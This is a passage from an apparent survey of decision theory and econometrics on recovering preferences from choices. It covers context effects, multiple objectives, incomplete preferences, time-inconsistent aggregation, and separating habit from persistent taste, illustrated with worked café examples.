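In their abstract, Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that the criterion is "not universally discerning". It doesn't rank the diner's chicken and steak, or two coffees whose order a decoy reverses, which are the comparisons an observer of context effects most wants to settle. Bernheim and Rangel suggest that principled refinements could fill some of the gaps, for instance by disregarding choices made under some frames, but the observer must then decide again which choices to trust.

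When the criterion does rank the options, its ranking may not match what the agent would like best. The guest never takes the large slice when another is available, so *P\** ranks it below both the medium and the small one. If the host wants to send a slice to her room, where nobody will see her eat it, the criterion recommends the small slice over the large one.

The approach defines welfare directly by choice, without reference to well-being or underlying objectives, so Bernheim would not describe this as a failure to measure her underlying taste. This definition answers the complaint about welfare, but it also means that *P\** isn't an estimate of a hidden utility function. *Decisions with Endogenous Frames* raises a different objection to both this approach and Salant and Rubinstein's, arguing that frames themselves can matter for welfare.

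Masatlioglu and colleagues object that *P\** can reverse a true preference when attention is limited. Their example is the supermarket from the previous section. The shopper prefers tea to coffee but never takes tea when coffee is in stock, because the tea is then in an aisle she doesn't visit, so coffee is better for her by Bernheim and Rangel's criterion.

The criterion has treated a drink she never saw as one she turned down. Masatlioglu and colleagues mention that Bernheim and Rangel had already allowed for this in 2007, saying that if we know an agent believes she is choosing from a different set of options, we should take that into account. This would correct the ranking, but the observer would need to know what she noticed, and the criterion's main attraction was that it didn't require a theory of how she chooses. Masatlioglu and colleagues' own method gets the ranking right because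 it assumes that her attention follows an attention filter, and it too can go wrong if that assumption is false.

Limited attention could also explain the decoy effect. Suppose a customer takes the plain coffee when the café sells only the plain and fine coffees, but takes the fine coffee when the $6 decoy is also on the menu. She may prefer the fine coffee but notice it only when the decoy is there, or she may prefer the plain coffee but overlook it when there are two expensive ones. If her attention works as an attention filter, the observer can infer only that she prefers the fine coffee to the decoy, since removing the decoy changed her choice.

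Masatlioglu and colleagues cite a 2009 experiment by Erich Teppan and Alexander Felfernig in which people who saw a decoy for each of two products chose as if there were no decoys. Unlike most other theories of the attraction effect, an attention filter can explain this pattern as well.

### What a recommendation adds

If the frame is a sign that recommends a drink, an observer can try to measure the sign's effect. *Frame-Dependent Random Utility* (Cheung and Masatlioglu, 2025) keeps the menu fixed and varies which options have a sign. In the model, an option *x* is worth *u(x)* without a sign and *u(x) + v(x)* with one, where *v(x)* is never negative.

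Suppose a customer takes tea when no drink has a sign, coffee when only coffee has one, and tea when only water has one. The observer learns that she likes tea best without signs, that a sign lifts coffee above tea, and that a sign doesn't lift water above tea. If signs lifted several drinks above tea, putting signs on two of them at once would show which she prefers when both have signs. But the observer can't tell whether she prefers coffee to water without signs, because she takes tea whenever neither has one.

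The model also restricts how a population's choices can vary with the signs. Suppose 70% of customers take tea when there are no signs, and 45% do when there is a sign on coffee alone or on water alone. Each sign draws away 25% of customers, so the two together can draw away at most 50%, leaving at least 20% with tea. If only 10% take tea when both signs are up, some customers must take tea when either sign is up alone but not when both are, which no customer with fixed values of *u* and *v* would do.

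Even when the model fits, the observer may not be able to tell how many customers are of each type. Cheung and Masatlioglu's example has two options, here tea and coffee:

| Sign on | Share who take tea |
|---|---|
| Neither | 60% |
| Tea only | 70% |
| Coffee only | 10% |
| Both | 40% |

The middle rows imply that 10% of customers always take tea, 30% always take coffee, and the other 60% take whichever drink has the only sign. Those in the 60% who would take tea both when there are no signs and when there are two could be anywhere from 20% to 30% of all customers. As in Fishburn's example, the data show how many people make each choice but not which choices the same person makes.

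A stronger assumption removes this uncertainty about the utilities. In a version based on Luce's ratio rule, each drink has a weight, a sign on a drink adds to its weight, and customers choose drinks in proportion to their weights. Suppose they choose tea, coffee and water 60%, 30% and 10% of the time when there are no signs, so we can use 60, 30 and 10 as the weights. If a sign on water raises its share to 25%, the sign must have added 20 to water's weight, since 30 is a quarter of 60 + 30 + 30. The observer can find every drink's weight, and what a sign adds to it, up to a common scale. This requires the shares without signs and, for each drink, at least one observation where it has a sign and some other drink doesn't.

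The choice shares don't show why the sign raised the water's weight from 10 to 30. The sign might have persuaded customers that ordinary water was special, or told them something true about its quality. It might also have made them notice the water, although Cheung and Masatlioglu leave limited attention to future work. They point out that their model also applies when the "frame" is faster delivery or a discount, which makes the option really better. An observer who wants to know what the water is worth to customers must therefore choose between the two weights on grounds other than the choice shares.

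## Agents with several objectives

The café customer wants a drink that tastes good, but she also wants to sleep tonight. Her order shows only how she settled that conflict today. To predict what she will order from another menu, an observer needs to know her objectives and how she combines them.

### Weighing taste against sleep

Suppose the observer knows how each drink scores on both objectives:

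| Drink | Taste | Sleep |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 10 | 0 |
| Tea | 6 | 7 |
| Decaf | 3 | 8 |
| Water | 0 | 10 |

The simplest rule is a weighted sum. She gives taste a weight *w* between 0 and 1, gives sleep a weight of 1 − *w*, and takes the drink with the highest total. Coffee then scores 10*w*, tea 7 − *w* and water 10 − 10*w*. If she takes tea when all three are available, *w* must lie between 1/3, where tea ties with water, and 7/11, where it ties with coffee. If she takes coffee over water when there is no tea, *w* must also be at least 1/2. The observer now knows what she takes from every menu of these three drinks, but any weight between 1/2 and 7/11 still fits her choices.

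Each choice shows only whether her weight on taste lies above or below a value at which two drinks tie. Adding drinks creates more of these values and narrows the interval, but the interval shrinks to a single number only if she happens to be indifferent between two drinks. The weight also depends on the units. If the observer had scored sleep out of 100 instead of 10, the same choices would put the weight on taste between 0.91 and 0.95, so the weight alone doesn't show how much she cares about taste.

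Decaf scores 8 − 5*w*. It beats tea only if *w* is below 1/4, and water only if *w* is above 2/5, so no weight makes it the best of the four. Yet no other drink is better than decaf on both objectives. Decaf never has the highest score because a customer who alternates between tea and water averages 3 for taste, the same as decaf, and 8.5 for sleep, compared with decaf's 8. On a graph of the scores, decaf lies below the line that joins tea and water, which means it is off the *convex frontier*. A customer who orders decaf from the full menu therefore can't be maximising a weighted sum of these scores. She may instead be choosing the tastiest drink with a sleep score of at least 8.

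The observer of the first customer can still learn from decaf. If the customer chooses it when the café offers only coffee and decaf, *w* must be below 8/15, which narrows the interval to between 0.50 and 0.53.

### A ranking for each menu

All this assumed that the observer knew the objectives, the scores and the rule. Kalai and colleagues assume none of these. In their approach, the agent has several rankings, and one of them governs each menu, as when frog's legs on the menu change how the diner ranks chicken and steak. Some set of rankings always fits, since the observer could use a separate one for every menu, so Kalai and colleagues look for the smallest set. With N options, it never needs more than N − 1 rankings:

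1. Pick an option *b* that the agent doesn't take from the full menu.
2. For every other option *a*, write down a ranking with *a* first and *b* second. That makes N − 1 rankings.
3. If she takes an option other than *b* from some menu, the ranking with that option first explains her choice.
4. If she takes *b*, the menu isn't the full one, so some option *x* is missing. In the ranking that starts with *x*, *b* is then the best option available.

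The circular customer prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea, and she takes tea from the full menu. With water as *b*, the first of the two rankings puts tea first, water second and coffee third, and the second reverses that order. The first ranking explains why she chooses tea over coffee and tea from the full menu, and the second explains why she chooses coffee over water and water over tea.

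As N grows, almost all choice functions need the full N − 1 rankings. To see why, suppose that an agent needed only N − 2. At least two options, *a* and *b*, would then never come first, and one of them, say *a*, would rank above *b* in at most half of the rankings. Now take any menu that contains *a*, *b* and the top option of each ranking that places *a* above *b*. The agent can never choose *a* from this menu, because each of those rankings places its top option above *a*, and the others place *b* above *a*. With 20 options, there are at least 512 such menus, and someone who chose at random would almost certainly take *a* from at least one of them. The bound in Kalai and colleagues' proof implies that fewer than 0.2% of choice functions for 20 options need fewer than 19 rankings.

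N − 1 rankings are enough to explain any agent's choices among N options, so an explanation that needs that many has no content. If two or three rankings explain an agent's choices from many menus, the observer has found a real pattern.

### Morality until it costs too much

Kalai and colleagues describe an agent who acts as morally as possible unless that would hurt her too much, in which case she takes the most selfish option. Suppose she has $100 and thinks that giving more is always more moral, but refuses to end up with less than $50. If a charity lets her give $20 or nothing, she gives $20. If it also lets her give $90, the most moral option would leave her with $10, so she gives nothing. Her choices violate contraction consistency, because removing the $90 option, which she didn't choose, makes her switch from giving nothing to giving $20.

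Two rankings explain her choices, one by morality and one by money kept. But the construction above, with $90 as *b*, gives another pair that fits equally well. One ranks giving nothing first, then $90, then $20, and the other reverses that order. Neither ranks the gifts by morality or by money kept. The observer can therefore infer that her choices require two rankings, but can't tell which two she uses.

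An agent with two objectives can also choose as if she had only one. Kalai and colleagues describe a "twin" who acts morally if the best available act is moral *enough*, and otherwise acts selfishly. If only gifts above $50 count as moral enough, she gives $90 whenever she can and otherwise keeps as much as possible. A single ranking of gifts ($90, then nothing, then $20) explains all her choices, so an observer has no reason to suspect a second motive.

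### When the shortest explanation is the wrong one

Daniel McFadden noted that people in restaurants tend to order the second-cheapest wine. The obvious explanation is that they want to save money but suspect that the cheapest bottle is undrinkable. For a list of four wines, numbered from cheapest to dearest, the smallest set of rankings that fits has two members:

- wine 2, wine 1, wine 4, wine 3;
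- wine 3, wine 4, wine 1, wine 2.

These rankings reproduce the diner's choice from every menu with at least two wines, but they don't reveal that the diner was thinking about price. Each doubling of the list adds one ranking, so always taking the second-best of N options needs log₂ N rankings, rounded up, or ten for a thousand wines.

The mismatch is worse for a voter who always picks the middle candidate on a left-right scale from any odd-sized set of candidates. Kalai and colleagues prove that with N candidates, explaining these choices takes more than N − 6√N rankings, which is close to the maximum for large N. They suggest that a better explanation would be that the voter balances two opposed objectives in every choice. Their method excludes this explanation because it lets only one ranking decide each choice. They present the method as a crude one, for cases where the observer knows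 only the choices.

Mistakes can also inflate the count. In Liang's version of the restaurant example, the diners have two rankings and occasionally slip, but fitting their choices perfectly takes six. Liang therefore penalizes each added ranking, so that the observer adds one only if it explains enough choices. Ian Crawford and Krishna Pendakur found that one utility function could explain at most two-thirds of the milk purchases in their data, while five explained them all. Liang's method classifies some of those five as noise.

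Knowing how many rankings there are isn't enough to identify them. Liang proves that most sets of rankings produce the same possible choices as some other set, as the two populations in Fishburn's example do. Liang also shows that an observer who knows the context of each choice can recover the exact rankings under some conditions. Even finding the smallest number of rankings may be impractical when the observer has seen only some of the menus. Apesteguia and Ballester (2007) prove in *On the Complexity of Rationalizing Behavior* that this problem is NP-complete.

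### Selves that compromise

In a *multi-self* model, each objective is a "self" with its own utility function, and a rule combines these functions. If the rule just adds up fixed utilities, the total is also a utility function, so the agent chooses as consistently as one with a single objective. Multiple selves can explain inconsistent choices only if the menu affects how much weight the rule gives each self.

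Suppose, for example, that each self's weight is the gap between its highest and lowest scores on the menu. A plain coffee scores 3 for taste and 6 for thrift, and a fine one scores 6 and 2. The weights are 3 for taste and 4 for thrift, so the plain coffee totals 3 × 3 + 4 × 6 = 33 and the fine one totals 3 × 6 + 4 × 2 = 26. Now the café adds an instant coffee that scores 0 for taste and 4 for thrift. The gap in taste widens to 6, which raises the plain coffee's total to 42 and the fine one's to 44. She therefore switches from the plain coffee to the fine one, although the instant coffee itself totals only 16.

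Ambrus and Rozen (2015) show in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models* that even a rule that an observer knows exactly typically has no testable implications unless the number of selves is limited. Their earlier *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* (2008) finds that if the rule satisfies an assumption called scale invariance, five utility functions are generically enough to account for each "mistake", or departure from consistent choice.

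Ambrus and Rozen conclude that researchers need reliable information on the number of selves. Researchers can count the members of a household or a committee, but it is much less clear how to count one person's objectives. Without a limit on that number set in advance, a good fit is no evidence for the model.

### Criteria in a fixed order

The observer can learn more if the agent uses the same criteria in the same order on every menu. In *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2007), the agent makes a shortlist by dropping every option that another one on the menu beats on the first criterion, then uses the second criterion to choose from the shortlist. A cautious investor might drop the portfolios that are much riskier than others on offer, then choose the remaining one with the highest expected return.

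This explains the circular customer's choices. She chooses tea from the full menu, but water over tea when those are the only two drinks, so water can't have reached the shortlist. Only coffee beats water, so "coffee over water" must belong to the first criterion. "Water over tea" must belong to the second, because otherwise tea wouldn't have reached the shortlist either. "Tea over coffee" could belong to either. *Rationalizing Boundedly Rational Choice* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2005) points out this ambiguity and contrasts it with consistent choices, which fit only one ranking.

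Another drink can resolve the ambiguity, as an example from Dutta and Horan (2013), in *Inferring Rationales from Choice*, shows. Suppose the café starts selling juice. In pairs, she takes coffee or water over juice, but juice over tea. From tea, coffee and juice, she takes the juice. Since coffee beats juice in a pair, tea must have kept coffee off the shortlist, so "tea over coffee" belongs to the first criterion. If she takes tea when all four drinks are available, every comparison has a definite place:

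| First criterion | Second criterion |
|---|---|
| Tea over coffee | Water over tea |
| Coffee over water | Coffee over juice |
| Water over juice | Juice over tea |

If she takes juice from the four instead, "juice over tea" could belong to either criterion. In general, Dutta and Horan show that *x* beats *y* on the first criterion if adding *x* to a menu from which she takes *y* makes her switch to some third option. They show that *x* beats *y* on the second if she takes *y* when *x* is available, but takes *x* from a smaller menu that still has both. Even someone who saw her choices from every menu could learn nothing else about the criteria. The second criterion could also repeat or contradict a comparison made by the first without affecting any choice.

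The model can fail, unlike a multi-self model with unlimited selves. Manzini and Mariotti prove that choices fit it exactly when they satisfy two conditions:

- *Expansion*: an option that she takes from each of two menus is also the one she takes from the two combined.
- *Weak WARP*: if she takes *x* over *y* both as a pair and from some larger menu, she doesn't take *y* from any menu in between that contains both.

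Of the 24 choice functions for three drinks, 12 satisfy both conditions: the 6 that come from a ranking and the 6 with circular pairwise choices. In the other 12, one drink is chosen over each of the others in pairs but not when all three are available. Adding more criteria wouldn't explain these choices, because an option that wins every pair can't be eliminated at any stage. The donor above also chooses this way, giving $20 when the alternative is nothing and when it is $90, but giving nothing when she has all three options. Kalai and colleagues' approach can accommodate her two motives, but no fixed sequence of criteria can produce her choices.

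The choices that the model does explain are common in some experiments. Manzini and Mariotti cite one in which 64% of subjects made cyclic choices among three options at least once, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A.

Knowing both criteria doesn't settle which one is the agent's preference. Dutta and Horan describe a survey respondent who must pick one product even when she has no favorite. Her first criterion reflects what she wants, and the second is a tie-breaker. They also describe a shopper whose first criterion determines which products she notices, so only the second reflects what she wants. If the two people make the same choices, an observer who wants to help them needs to know which criterion reflects what each of them wants.

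### Indifferent or undecided

The survey respondent has an *incomplete* preference, which leaves some pairs of options unranked. This is natural for someone with several objectives and no settled view of how much each one matters. Suppose the café customer thinks the weight on taste should be between 0.4 and 0.6, but can't be more precise. She prefers tea to coffee and to water, because tea scores higher at every weight in that range. She can't rank coffee and water, because coffee scores higher than water above 0.5 and lower below it.

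A set of utility functions, one for each weight, describes her better than any single function. She prefers one option to another when every function in the set ranks it higher. *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (Ok, Ortoleva and Riella, 2012) extends this to uncertain outcomes. It distinguishes an agent who can't decide how likely the outcomes are from one who can't decide how much she values them, and represents the second agent by a single probability distribution and several utility functions.

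In the first example, the interval of weights arose because the observer didn't know the customer's definite weight. Here the customer herself has no definite weight, but an observer can't distinguish the two cases from a single order. As *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness* (2005) explains, someone who must choose from a pair will take one of the two, and a person with complete preferences could have made the same choice.

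Recording every option she would accept, not only the one she takes, helps the observer tell indifference from indecision. Suppose she would accept either coffee or water. She may be indifferent between them, with a weight of exactly 0.5, or undecided. The café then adds a slightly better coffee that scores 11 for taste and 0 for sleep. If she was indifferent, the better coffee beats both other drinks, so she accepts only that one. If she was undecided, it beats the ordinary coffee at every weight but doesn't clearly beat water, so she accepts the better coffee or the water.

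The undecided customer now rejects ordinary coffee while accepting water, though she accepted both before. This violates the consistency axiom for choices with ties. *Indifference or indecisiveness?* (Eliaz and Ok, 2006) relaxes the weak axiom so that such choices count as consistent, and shows that an observer may then be able to tell indecision from indifference. Lombardi (2007) connects this weaker axiom with a requirement on choices: no accepted option is worse than another available one, and every rejected option is worse than some accepted one. The undecided customer meets this requirement because the ordinary coffee she rejects is worse than the better coffee she accepts.

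The test depends on finding an option that is better than one of the two but not the other, and on her reporting every option she would accept.

### Objectives with different discount factors

Objectives can also differ in how much they depend on the future. A *discount factor*, γ, is the weight on the next period's payoff relative to this period's. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of someone who each day must either work or play. A day of play is worth 0.5 with γ = 0.5, so she cares little about future play. A day of work is worth 0.3 with γ = 0.9. Adding up the discounted values of the two objectives gives:

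| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work every day | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work every day | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But tomorrow she faces the same options with the same values, so she puts off work again. If this continues, she ends up with the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proves that this problem isn't peculiar to the example. No overall preference can meet all of these conditions:

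- It satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, as each objective does.
- It is *dynamically consistent*, as each objective is, so that today's preference about what to do tomorrow is the same as tomorrow's.
- It is indifferent between two plans whenever every objective is.
- Every objective can make a difference to it.
- The method of combining objectives works for any objectives, including those with different discount factors.

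The theorem also requires at least three plans, none of which is a mixture of the other two, and assumes that preferences don't depend on the past. Objectives with the same discount factor can be combined without difficulty.

The proof uses John Harsanyi's theorem that, given the axioms and the indifference condition, the overall value is a weighted sum of the objectives' values, plus a constant. Suppose two plans start with the same action today and, evaluated tomorrow, differ in value by D₁ for one objective and D₂ for the other. Evaluated today, their overall difference is w₁γ₁D₁ + w₂γ₂D₂. If the agent is dynamically consistent, this difference must also equal her own discount factor times tomorrow's overall difference, or γ(w₁D₁ + w₂D₂). The two expressions can be equal across plans with varied D₁ and D₂ only if γ₁ = γ₂ = γ.

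Pitis solves this by letting the weights depend on history. After each day, each weight is multiplied by its objective's discount factor. If both weights start at 1, they are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work on the second day. Starting work then is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing one more day first is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, so she keeps to her plan. Her surroundings are the same as the day before, but play now counts for less. In this example, she only needs to remember how many days have passed. In general, one extra number per objective is enough. The theorem fixes only the ratio between the new weights, here 5 to 9, not their common scale.

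Pitis acknowledges a drawback of dynamic consistency, which is that the first day's preferences determine what happens on all later days. That seems reasonable for one person's working week, but much less so when each "day" is a generation. Pitis therefore suggests letting the influence of early preferences fade, which makes the agent somewhat less consistent. The theorem describes what a consistent agent's rewards must look like, but real people may be inconsistent.

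An observer could misread either kind of person. If she plays on Monday and works from Tuesday on, this cannot be her only best plan under fixed daily values for work and play and a single discount factor. An observer who assumed these would have to conclude that she was indifferent or that her tastes had changed. If she puts off work every day, her record is identical to that of someone who sees no value in work.

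## Habits, past choices and lasting differences in taste

A customer who orders tea every morning may simply like tea better than coffee. Or she may order it out of habit, and might now be drinking coffee every morning if the café had run out of tea on her first few visits. Aguirregabiria, Gu and Luo (2018), in *Sufficient Statistics for Unobserved Heterogeneity in Structural Dynamic Logit Models*, trace this distinction to the economist James Heckman, who separated true from spurious dynamics in 1981. The dynamics are true if there is *state dependence*, meaning that a past choice changes present utility. They are spurious if people differ in lasting ways that the observer can't see, so that yesterday's order predicts today's without affecting it. ("State" here means the condition her past choices have left her in. In the discussion of bets it meant a way the world might turn out.)

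### Two cafés with the same receipts

Suppose two cafés sell only tea and coffee, in equal amounts. In the taste café, half the customers order tea on 90% of visits and the other half on 10%, regardless of what they ordered before. In the habit café, the customers are all alike, and each repeats her last order with probability 82%.

An observer who sees only two visits by each customer can't tell the cafés apart. In the taste café, the share of customers who order tea twice is 0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 41%. In the habit café it is 0.5 × 0.82, which is also 41%. In both cafés, another 41% order coffee twice, 9% switch from tea to coffee, and 9% switch from coffee to tea.

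A third visit separates them:

| Orders over three visits | Taste café | Habit café |
|---|---|---|
| The same drink each time | 73% | 67% |
| One switch, such as tea, tea, coffee | 18% | 30% |
| A switch and back, such as tea, coffee, tea | 9% | 3% |

After two teas, the chance of a third is 89% in the taste café, where the second tea is further evidence that the customer is a tea lover. The chance is 82% in the habit café, where only her last drink matters. The sequence of past choices matters only in the habit café. A customer there who had tea and then coffee takes tea next with probability 18%, and one who had coffee and then tea does so with probability 82%. In the taste café, both probabilities are 50%.

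The utility functions behind these receipts are very different. Under softmax with β = 1, the taste café's customers value their favourite drink ln 9 (2.20) more than the other. The habit café's customers value the two drinks equally, apart from a bonus of ln(0.82/0.18) (1.52) for whichever they had last. If coffee runs out for a day and everyone has tea, half the taste café's customers will order tea the next day, compared with 82% of the habit café's.

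Three visits still don't show exactly how tastes vary in the taste café. Suppose that 32% of customers always ordered tea, 32% always ordered coffee and 36% tossed a coin each time. Every sequence of three orders would be as common as before. A fourth visit would reveal a small difference, since 34.3% of these customers would order four teas in a row, compared with 32.8% in the original café. In *Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes*, de Paula and Tamer (2026) study people who each have a stable probability of taking up a treatment. They show that a few choices per person identify only some averages, such as the average probability and the average of its square. A single round of choices can't distinguish people with stable probabilities from people whose decisions are fixed in advance, but repeated choices make the assumption of stable probabilities testable.

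### Tastes that drift

The three-visit test works only if tastes stay fixed. In a third café, the drift café, each customer always orders the drink she currently prefers. Between visits, her preference flips with probability 18%, regardless of what she has ordered. She therefore repeats her last order 82% of the time, like a customer of the habit café, and the two cafés produce the same frequencies for sequences of any length. Her last order predicts the next one better than earlier orders do, but only because it is the most recent evidence of her taste.

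In this example, free choices between tea and coffee cannot distinguish habit from drift, however many are recorded. Orders placed the day after a day without coffee do show the difference, provided the shortage has nothing to do with what customers want. On that next day, 82% of the habit café's customers order tea, compared with only 50% of the drift café's.

Even if that day had a lasting effect, the cause might not be habit. A customer who had never tried the tea might have learned that she likes it, which would change her beliefs but not her tastes.

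### Cancelling out the tastes

Most studies have no such accident, so they use a *panel*, a record of several choices by each of many people, and assume that tastes are fixed and that choices follow softmax. Suppose tea is worth *a* more than coffee to a customer, and whichever drink she had last gets a bonus of *h*. With β = 1, her odds of choosing tea are exp(a + h) after tea and exp(a − h) after coffee.

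Now compare two records, *tea, tea, coffee, coffee* and *tea, coffee, tea, coffee*. They have the same first and last orders and the same number of teas. Given that she starts with tea, dividing the probability of the first record by that of the second leaves

exp(a + h) / exp(a − h) = exp(2h).

The ratio does not depend on her taste *a*, so it is the same for every customer and for the whole population, whatever mixture of tastes it contains. It is 1 in the taste café and about 21 in the habit café. With only three visits, the observer could compare *tea, tea, coffee* with *tea, coffee, tea*. The first is more common if *h* is positive, but how much more common depends on *a*, so the observer could detect a habit this way but not measure its strength.

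The calculation takes the first order as given, but that order already reflects the customer's tastes and any habits she had before the record began. Aguirregabiria and colleagues warn that a wrong assumption about how tastes and first choices are related can badly bias the estimates.

When prices change, two records with the same drinks in a different order no longer differ only through habit. Earlier methods relied on customers who faced nearly the same prices on two successive occasions. *Dynamic Panel Multinomial Logit Models* (Dano, Honoré and Weidner, 2026) removes this restriction. Its method keeps the denominator of each day's softmax probability but pairs it with the drink chosen on another day. The product of these reshuffled terms still contains the same drinks, so dividing it by the original product cancels the tastes. The resulting weight depends only on the observed choices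 and prices, the habit bonuses and the effect of price.

If the reshuffling links all the days in a single cycle, the reshuffled products are probabilities that add up to one, which gives equations that the true bonuses and price effect must satisfy. With three purchases after the first, for example, the share of households that buy cola on the earliest of the three must equal the *weighted* share that buy it on the next. Dano and colleagues find that equations without taste terms generally require at least three choices after the first, as in the tea and coffee example.

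They apply the method to 47,933 soft drink purchases by 8,100 American households in 2019, sorted into five categories such as cola and citrus. Households bought the same category as last time in 59% of cases. In a standard model that includes income, household size and race, but no hidden differences in taste, the estimated habit bonuses are between 1.5 and 2.5. Allowing each household its own fixed tastes lowers them to between 0.02 and 0.29. Having bought cola last time multiplies the odds of buying it again by 4.6 in the standard model and by 1.15 in the model with fixed tastes. The estimated effect of price hardly changes.

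Most of the apparent habit in these data seems to come from lasting differences between households. The model would count drifting tastes as habit, so the small bonuses also suggest that tastes drift little, unless a wish for variety offsets the effect of the drift.

Some features of utility remain hidden even if the model is right. In its general form, each past choice can affect the utility of every drink differently. Three kinds of change then leave all choice probabilities the same:

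- A past coffee raises or lowers the utility of every drink today by the same amount.
- Tea gains the same amount whatever the customer had last, which is indistinguishable from a stronger taste for tea.
- An influence such as income, which is the same for all drinks on a given day, becomes more important for every drink by the same amount.

Researchers therefore have to fix some of these numbers by convention. In the soft drink study, Dano and colleagues instead assume that a past purchase affects only the category bought, which is enough when there are at least three categories. If yesterday's coffee changed the value of all drinks equally, the observer can't tell under either approach whether it left the customer better or worse off today. A customer who foresaw the harm would order less coffee, but the observer couldn't distinguish this from liking coffee less.

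The method also doesn't recover anyone's full utility function, because it measures habits by eliminating tastes. Predicting how a whole market would respond to a change requires knowing the distribution of tastes as well. Aguirregabiria and colleagues note that, without further assumptions, the data may only narrow this distribution to a set of possibilities.

### Testing for habits without a formula

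Samuelson wrote in 1952 that the wine he drank yesterday, and the wine he would drink tomorrow, could be expected to affect his choice between wine and milk today. Crawford (2009), in *Habits Revealed*, tests the first half of this idea without assuming softmax or any other formula. In the simplest version, a consumer plans her spending to maximise the sum over all periods of

γᵗ⁻¹ × u(cₜ, aₜ, aₜ₋₁),

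where aₜ is her consumption of tobacco in period *t*, cₜ is her consumption of everything else, and γ is her discount factor. She knows future prices and interest rates and can borrow and save.

The price of tobacco then equals what smoking is worth to her now plus what having smoked will be worth next period. Suppose a pack costs €4 and will reduce her enjoyment next period by the equivalent of €3. The last pack she buys must be worth €7 to her now. The observer sees only the €4 and has to look for a way to split the price in each period that makes her purchases consistent.

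To check a proposed split, the observer treats present and past tobacco as separate goods with their own prices. For any cycle of periods, buying each period's bundle at the prices of the period before it in the cycle must cost at least as much in total as buying each bundle at its own period's prices. This is stricter than GARP, because an extra unit of money must be worth the same to the consumer in every period. Once the observer picks a discount factor, linear programming can find a suitable split or show that none exists. Crawford therefore tries many discount factors.

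The data come from a Spanish survey that followed households for up to eight quarters between 1985 and 1997. Crawford tested 2,388 tobacco-buying households separately, so their tastes could differ in any way. He also simulated random choices to see how often they would pass the test. The last column below shows the actual pass rate minus the random one, a measure of success that Selten proposed.

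| Model | Households that pass | Random choices that pass | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GARP, each quarter's budget taken as given | 97.2% | 96.1% | 1.1 |
| Planning over time, no habits | 4.6% | 3.1% | 1.5 |
| Tobacco habit lasting one quarter | 24.4% | 24.6% | −0.2 |
| Tobacco habit lasting two quarters | 91.3% | 79.8% | 11.5 |
| One-quarter habits in all goods | 98.5% | 90.9% | 7.6 |

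The rise from 5% to 24% does not support the one-quarter habit model, because random choices gain just as much from adding that habit, though Crawford considers the rise a substantial improvement. The two-quarter habit does better, with a pass rate 11.5 points above chance. Each further lag makes the test weaker, and once there are as many lags as observations, any behaviour passes.

Failures are also hard to interpret. Half the households that failed would have passed with a change of at most half a percentage point in the interest rate they faced. Among those that passed the one-quarter test, quarterly discount factors from 0.95 to 1 did almost equally well, so the test provides little information about how patient they were.

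Another model treats addiction as a single stock that all past smoking adds to. Demuynck and Verriest (2013), in *I'll never forget my first cigarette*, find that this model fits Spanish cigarette purchases better than a model of short-lived habits, after adjusting for how easily each model can fit data. Habits may also be stronger for some goods than for others. Dynan (2000), in *Habit Formation in Consumer Preferences*, found no evidence of habits in the annual food spending of American households.

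The second half of Samuelson's remark concerns anticipation. A consumer might enjoy today's wine more because she is looking forward to tomorrow's. Crawford and Polisson (2013) prove in *Testing for Intertemporal Nonseparability* that if nothing is assumed about the form of utility, models of habit and models of anticipation fit exactly the same finite records of prices, interest rates and purchases. An observer can therefore find that consumption in different periods is linked, but can't tell whether habit or anticipation links it.

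### When the past is only evidence

*Dynamic random utility* assumes that past choices never affect utility, but lets tastes change over time in any way. The drift café is a simple case. Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki (2019), in *Dynamic Random Utility*, show that the model still restricts behaviour, because past choices can matter only through what they reveal about tastes.

In their example, customers at two stores have the same mix of tastes, and 80% at each store buy ordinary milk while the rest buy organic. One store also stocks a second organic brand that week. Since ordinary milk has the same share at both stores, the extra brand didn't draw away any of its buyers. Those buyers therefore have the same mix of tastes at both stores, and if both stock the same two brands the next week, they must make the same choices on average. If they don't, seeing a brand they didn't buy must have influenced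 them, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect.

The model can also explain behaviour that seems to violate random utility. Suppose 30% of parents at one school choose a private after-school centre, compared with 20% at another, even though only the first school offers its own, cheaper programme. Under random utility, this extra option couldn't make the private centre more popular if parents at both schools had the same tastes. But parents chose their schools, and those who chose the first may have a greater need for care outside the home.

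An observer never sees the first school's parents choose from a menu without the cheaper programme. If a lottery decides who gets a place, parents who apply to the first school and lose have the same tastes, on average, as those who win, so their choices at the second school show what the winners would choose without the cheaper programme. Frick and colleagues require that the odds of the lottery not affect these choices, and an experimenter can check this by varying the odds.

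This reasoning fails if attending a school changes what parents want, so a lottery can also test for habits. Suppose the café gives every customer a scratch card that wins either a tea or a coffee, with equal probability. Under dynamic random utility, tea winners and coffee winners should order tea equally often the next day. In the habit café, the tea winners order it 82% of the time and the coffee winners 18%. Repeated orders alone don't contradict dynamic random utility, because persistent tastes also produce them.

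In Pramanik (2026), *Stochastic Choice with Distribution-Dependent Preferences*, choices affect tastes, but not only through each person's own habits. An observer infers the distribution of tastes from past behaviour, and this inferred distribution affects both present utility and how tastes develop. In Pramanik's example, investors choose between a safe and a risky asset. Their trades change the apparent mood of the market, which changes how much risk investors want to take. Under dynamic random utility, the same trades would reveal the investors' attitudes to risk without changing them.

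Pramanik proves that if this feedback shows up in choices, no dynamic random utility model can reproduce them. The two models agree only when neither current choices nor later behaviour responds to the inferred distribution. An experimenter could look for such a response by showing randomly chosen investors different genuine samples of recent trades. If their later choices differ, their tastes may have responded to the apparent mood, although they might also have learned something about the assets from the trades. A person's own habits need a different test, such as the scratch cards, because repeated orders from one menu can look the same with or without habits.

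### Utility over whole histories

A customer's choice may depend on more than her last drink. She might avoid having the same drink three days running, keep a promise she made a month ago, or treat herself after a week without coffee. A utility function over whole histories can represent all of these patterns because it assigns a number to each complete sequence of drinks instead of to each drink.

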